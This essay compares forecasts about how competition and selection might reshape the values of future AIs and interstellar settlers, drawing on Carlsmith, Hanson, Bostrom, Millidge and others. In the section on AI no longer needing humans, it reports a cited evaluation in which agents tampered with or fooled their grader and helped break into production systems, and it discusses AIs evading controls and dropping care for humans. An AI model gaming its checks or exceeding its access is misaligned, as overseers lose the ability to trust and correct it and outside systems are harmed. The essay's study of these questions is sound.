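Carlsmith separates competition that leaves everyone worse off from competition that favours one side's values. Two countries in an arms race might both prefer smaller arsenals, so they would both gain from a reliable agreement. But an agreement doesn't solve the problem when one side likes what the other wants to stop. He thinks Alexander's essay doesn't separate these cases well enough.

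Suppose two settlers compete for the same 100 stars. Either can burn 40% of the resources at every star it reaches to travel 1% faster. The faster settler gets all the stars, and if their speeds are equal, each gets half. A careful settler wants to use the resources, while a locust always burns them.

| Contest | What a careful settler keeps, in stars' worth of resources |
|---|---|
| Two careful settlers agree not to burn | 50 each |
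| Two careful settlers both burn | 30 each |
| Only one of two careful settlers burns | 60 for the one that burns, 0 for the other |
| A careful settler burns against a locust | 30 |
| A careful settler doesn't burn against a locust | 0 |

Two careful settlers would both gain by agreeing not to burn, like the two players in Wei Dai's race for a second galaxy. A locust has no reason to agree. The careful settler can still save 30 by copying the locust, so its values don't vanish, but it can't recover the other 20.

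This depends on the locust wanting the burning itself. A rival that wanted to hold as many stars as possible might accept a border if fighting would leave it with fewer. Carlsmith admits that locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he picked them from all possible value systems and real competition may never produce them. But he thinks selection could still push values in their direction. An agent that starts to want power for its own sake may gain a small advantage, and its successors may gain more by going further.

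Alexander uses the term "multipolar trap" for a situation in which competitors keep sacrificing other values to gain an advantage. Surplus resources and physical limits can restrain this. Even a ruthless employer has to let human workers sleep. New technology can remove such limits, and an AI worker doesn't need sleep. But competitors would lose every other value only if giving up each one kept bringing an advantage. A value that helps its holders compete, or doesn't hinder them, can survive.

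### Hanson's race to the stars

In Hanson's model, a colony grows at a star and then launches many small craft, most of which fail on the way. The first craft to reach an empty star keeps it. Each colony decides for itself when to launch and how fast its craft should fly. Colonies inherit their founders' preferences, but these sometimes change.

If each colony at the front founded two new ones on average, that would be more than its lineage needs to stay there. Some lineage could then give up part of this growth to build faster craft or launch them sooner, and its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. The process stops only when the leaders have no growth left to give up. By then, on average, only one of the craft launched from each star survives to found a colony.

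Settlers at the front therefore devote themselves to keeping up, whatever the first settlers wanted. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. They leave behind resources that take too long to turn into new craft, so a more patient value system could follow and use them. A second wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would eventually reach about half as much space, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. Hanson leaves such waves, property rights and agreements between colonies for later work. In Hanson (2008), the mix of settlers' values depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

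The conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but selection needs many generations to produce it. *Space races*, a study of fast settlement, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which allow many generations of selection, whereas long-range settlement would involve only a few. Covering four billion light-years takes 400 million generations in hops of ten light-years, but only 40 in hops of 100 million light-years. A variant that starts as one colony in a million and gains 1% on the others per generation needs about 1,390 generations to make up half of all colonies. After 40 generations, it still makes up fewer than two colonies in a million.

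### When a small speed advantage takes everything

How much a faster settler wins also depends on where the settlers start and whether they can defend what they hold. Suppose one is 1% faster than the other:

- **Same starting point:** The faster settler reaches every star first and takes all the new territory.
- **Starting points ten light-years apart:** If craft can fly past each other's colonies, the slower settler is first only within a ball about 500 light-years in radius. In the direction away from its rival, it keeps its lead for 1,000 light-years, by which time the rival has covered 1,010. The faster settler then surrounds it.
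- **Separate regions that each can defend:** Each region's volume grows with the cube of its settler's speed. Since 1.01³ is about 1.03, the faster settler gets 50.7% of the total and the slower one 49.3%.

Greater distances also protect the slower settler. If the two started a billion light-years apart, the slower one would keep its lead for 100 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe would put the remaining stars out of reach long before the faster one caught up.

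The third case ends so differently from most of the earlier examples because volume grows with the cube of time, not exponentially. After time *t*, a settler with speed *v* has filled a sphere of volume (4/3)π(*vt*)³. Dividing one settler's volume by the other's cancels *t* and leaves the cube of the ratio of their speeds. With exponential growth at rates *r* and *s*, the ratio of sizes is *e*^((*r* − *s*)*t*), which grows without limit if *r* > *s*.

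| Time from an equal start | Share of a lineage growing at 10.1% a year against 10% | Share of a settler moving 1% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| 1,000 years | 73% | 50.7% |
| 10,000 years | 99.995% | 50.7% |

A head start gives a lasting proportional advantage under exponential growth, but one that shrinks over time under expansion at a constant speed. If two lineages both grow by 10% a year and one starts a century earlier, it stays about 13,800 times as large as long as both keep growing at that rate. If two settlers expand over separate regions at the same constant speed, with the same head start, the earlier one has 37% more territory 1,000 years after it starts but only 0.3% more after 100,000 years.

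Exponential growth can't last in space. Bostrom notes that even settlers moving at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of time, while a population can grow exponentially. Between its thousandth and two-thousandth year, a sphere expanding at constant speed grows eightfold in volume. In that time, a population that doubles every century would grow 1,024-fold. Lineages would soon fill whatever territory they held, and a higher growth rate would only help them fill it sooner.

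A border could therefore protect a careful settler where an agreement couldn't. If a locust is 1% faster, a settler that can defend its region keeps 49.3 of every 100 stars without burning anything, compared with the 30 it could save in an open race. But if attack is easier than defence, the locust can use its half to take the rest. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage at perhaps 80%. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about interstellar wars.

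### Bostrom's joyless economies

Both of Bostrom's scenarios begin with uploads, which are human minds running on computers. In one scenario, uploads outsource more and more of their abilities, such as arithmetic, language and even personal decisions, to specialised modules. Those that insist on doing things for themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy may end up containing a great deal of intelligence but no conscious beings to benefit from it. In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work.

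Bostrom calls the losers of this competition eudaemonic agents, meaning those that stay conscious and do some things simply because they enjoy them. He thinks it would be a disaster for them to be outcompeted, even if they kept everything they owned and only their share of total resources shrank, because their rivals would take resources that the eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

The rise in average incomes over the past two centuries is poor evidence against this. Incomes rose because economies grew faster than populations, and people have far fewer children than they could support. But uploads could copy themselves in days. If their numbers doubled every week while the economy doubled every year, average income would fall to about 0.1% of its starting level within ten weeks.

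Art and play may have spread among our ancestors partly because they advertised health and skill. Bostrom doubts that this benefit would preserve them among advanced minds, since such a mind could demonstrate its abilities by letting an auditor inspect it, which would take fewer resources than art or play.

Bostrom argues that eudaemonic agents will lose share if enjoyment and consciousness slow growth and nobody restrains competition, but he doesn't predict that either scenario will happen. The conclusion follows from the two conditions, but he gives no strong reason to accept the first, and says that we have none to reject it either. Patient eudaemonic agents might also put off enjoyment until the contest is over. This works better in a race for a limited number of stars than in an economy where competition never ends and they might have to put off enjoyment forever. Bostrom points out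 that even open war needn't eliminate them, because some could join the winning alliance, and advanced minds might be able to make such alliances permanent.

### Millidge's case for cooperative values

Millidge also imagines a huge number of AIs competing hard, but he is more hopeful about what they would value. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, and every successful species creates opportunities for others. Competition among AIs may therefore leave many types of mind, although variety alone wouldn't make them kind.

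His argument for kindness comes from human history. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with anger at cheats. Cultures then turned these feelings into principles such as justice and liberalism, which let large groups of strangers work together. AIs that faced the same problems might arrive at similar values. Millidge gives six conditions:

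- Many agents have roughly equal power.
- They can all gain from dealing with one another.
- Cheating is possible, but others can deter it.
- Agents remember how others have behaved.
- They can communicate well.
- They can't afford to calculate the best action every time, so they rely on rules such as "don't steal".

He isn't sure that AIs would meet them. AIs that could read one another's thoughts might make cheating impossible, and then they wouldn't need values that guard against it. They might merge instead of trading. With enough computing power, they could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them and wouldn't need moral rules.

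Large differences in power are less of a problem than they seem, because the strongest AI can still be weaker than several others combined. If one AI holds 30% of all resources and seven others hold 10% each, any four of the seven can outweigh it. But they don't need weak allies, and humans with a fraction of 1% would hardly matter to either side.

Commenters on the talk objected that cooperation isn't the same as caring. One compared useful habits to a type of appointment calendar, which people drop as soon as they find a better one. An AI that acts like a friend only because it is useful to do so will stop when it no longer is, unlike someone who values friendship for its own sake. Another said that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. A third was not reassured by how humans, who cooperate with each other, have treated other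 species.

Millidge largely accepted this. He replied that competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so reliably, and that cooperation among AIs needn't include humans. He forecasts which values will become common among AIs of similar strength over a long period, when values are passed on through both selection and culture. His six conditions give fairly good reason to expect cooperation within that group, but not care for those too weak to join it.

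### When AI no longer needs humans

In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. In Lo and Zhao's model, such kindness is conditional, because selection for an inherited tendency to help weakens, and may disappear, as AI lineages come to need fewer human repairs.

The outcome also depends on the sizes of the two populations. More humans can repair more AI systems, which makes helping humans more worthwhile, and more help lets the human population grow. The same process can run in reverse. If AI can grow without people, either trend can reinforce itself, so the same kinds of AI could end up alongside a thriving human population or a vanishing one, depending on the starting conditions. If AI can't recover without people, human decline also weakens AI, so in the model AI can't drive the human population to zero, even when it helps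 too little for people to prosper.

Strict control may only delay the erosion. Humans can refuse to deploy unhelpful systems, but once they lift the restrictions, selection again favours whichever systems spread fastest. Systems may also learn to defeat the controls. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's production systems. The incident shows that AI agents can attack the systems that judge them, but not that lineages that do so come to make up a larger share of AI systems.

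In the model, the erosion happens whenever helping uses resources and no longer brings any reward. Whether and when it will happen to real systems depends on how fast they are learning to recover on their own, which nobody has measured. Developers could also keep training AI to be helpful for reasons unrelated to repairs.

### Lock-in as an end to selection

All these forecasts assume that competition continues. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could make institutions and their values extremely stable. It traces past instability to causes such as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and social or technological changes that favoured new values. An institution run by AI might avoid most of these, because software needn't age and a worldwide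 institution would have no foreign enemies.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how leaders might fix the future's course by writing a constitution, training an AGI to understand and enforce it, and giving the AGI enough power to do so. MacAskill also lists other developments that could have this effect: a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability to modify oneself permanently. He isn't very confident that any of these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth steering.

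Some of these changes could have lasting effects without ending selection. If settlers spread to thousands of stars, their early choices might shape the result for billions of years while their descendants kept competing. Selection among values ends only if one institution controls all the important decisions, can suppress every rival, and passes on its values almost perfectly. Selection would almost certainly end if all three conditions were met, so the disagreement is about whether they could be.

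An institution with a 0.1% chance of losing its values in each century has about a 37% chance of keeping them for 100,000 years. To have a 90% chance of keeping them for a million years, its risk must be below about one in 95,000 per century. Any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to failure, but a falling risk may not. If the risk is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

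Bostrom proposes something similar for settlers. They would carry a basic desire to obey certain laws, pass it on to all their successors, and make their checks stricter as technology improved. He also suggests that an agent could let a trusted copy of its earlier self undo any change that altered its values in ways it wouldn't have approved.

Distance makes it harder for an AI to preserve its values, because a probe billions of light-years away would have to make nearly all its decisions alone. Millidge expects that an AI wouldn't send probes it couldn't trust to keep its values. Holding back would be safe if it had no rivals, but other AIs that didn't mind what their probes came to value would take the territory it left empty.

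Even a perfect lock-in would preserve only the values that were dominant when it began, and earlier competition might have selected those values.

### What evidence would separate the forecasts

The proposed experiment with equally able agents that have different ultimate goals could also test Bostrom's forecast, if pursuing some of the goals used up resources during the contest and only half the groups knew when it would end. If patient agents put off their goals and do as well as the others whether or not they know the end date, competition changes values less than he fears. If they do as well only when they know the end date, that would give some support to his worry about endless competition.

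To test Millidge's forecast, researchers could gradually remove one trading partner's power to reward or punish the others. If the other agents still treated it fairly, their cooperation would not depend entirely on what they gained from it. The researchers would also have to track whether these agents lost share to others that exploited the weak partner, because even sincere fairness could be disappearing.

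Testing Lo and Zhao's forecast would require records from real failures showing how much each system's recovery depended on people and whether people restored the most helpful systems first. Evidence that helpfulness fell fastest in the lineages that had become most independent would support the forecast. If independent lineages stayed just as helpful for many generations, something other than dependence on people would have to explain their helpfulness.

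Researchers could gather evidence about lock-in by measuring, over repeated redesigns, how often an AI system's goals change when it builds a successor, and whether this happens less often as the systems improve. If the rate levelled off well above zero, values would keep changing and selection would have new variants to act on.

Short experiments could easily miss slow changes. Suppose a caring value system and a ruthless one start with equal shares, and caring slows growth by 0.1% per round. After 25 rounds, the caring system still has 49.4%. Nobody would notice that drop in a market of 20 agents, where each agent is 5% of the population. After 1,000 rounds, the same handicap would reduce the caring system's share to about 27%.

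The forecasts about space depend on how much extra speed a settler gains by burning more resources and on whether a defender can hold a star against a larger attacker, so no contest between language models can show whether those forecasts are right.

### What preventing the competition would cost

Bostrom favours changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing minds that outsource everything and subsidising eudaemonic ones. He rejects simply keeping growth-maximising agents from appearing. Some people already have such values, and others could acquire them as they learned or modified themselves, so stopping this might require a society in which nothing ever changed.

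Suppose growth-maximisers and eudaemonic agents start with equal resources. Without transfers, the growth-maximisers' resources grow by 10% per cycle and the eudaemonic agents' by 6%. If a government gives the eudaemonic agents 2% of the resources the growth-maximisers held at the start of each cycle, both groups grow by 8% per cycle and their shares stay equal.

| After 100 cycles, from a starting total of 1 | Without the tax | With the tax |
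|---|---|---|
| Held by growth-maximisers | 6,890 | 1,100 |
| Held by eudaemonic agents | 170 | 1,100 |
| Total | 7,060 | 2,200 |

The tax leaves the economy less than a third as large as it would have been, but the eudaemonic agents have more than six times as much.

The tax fails if a neighbouring country doesn't adopt it. A country of untaxed growth-maximisers that starts with 1% of the world's resources would catch up with the taxed economy in about 250 cycles. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution for long. A singleton could be a democratic government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that nearly everyone enforced. Alexander similarly hopes for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to restrain competition for the sake of human values.

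Such power is dangerous in itself. Bostrom warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Carlsmith says control might involve bans on creating certain kinds of agents, and limits on settlement, reproduction, technology and weapons. He compares it to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. People who ask for more control tend to picture the version they would like, but they might get tyranny, or just incompetence and stagnation. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control, at least over locusts.

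If defence has an 80% chance of succeeding, as one commenter estimated, then leaving locusts alone loses about 20% of the future's value on average, because locusts win everything in the remaining cases. A plan that reliably stopped locusts but had a 25% chance of ending in a worthless, permanent tyranny would be worse than doing nothing, while the same plan with a 5% chance would be better. Nobody has good estimates of either risk, and a narrow ban on locusts may be much safer than control over every kind of competition.

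Strong defences also wouldn't remove the need for control if a small group could destroy everything. The same commenter gave the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. If anyone could trigger it, every settled region would need policing, however secure its borders.
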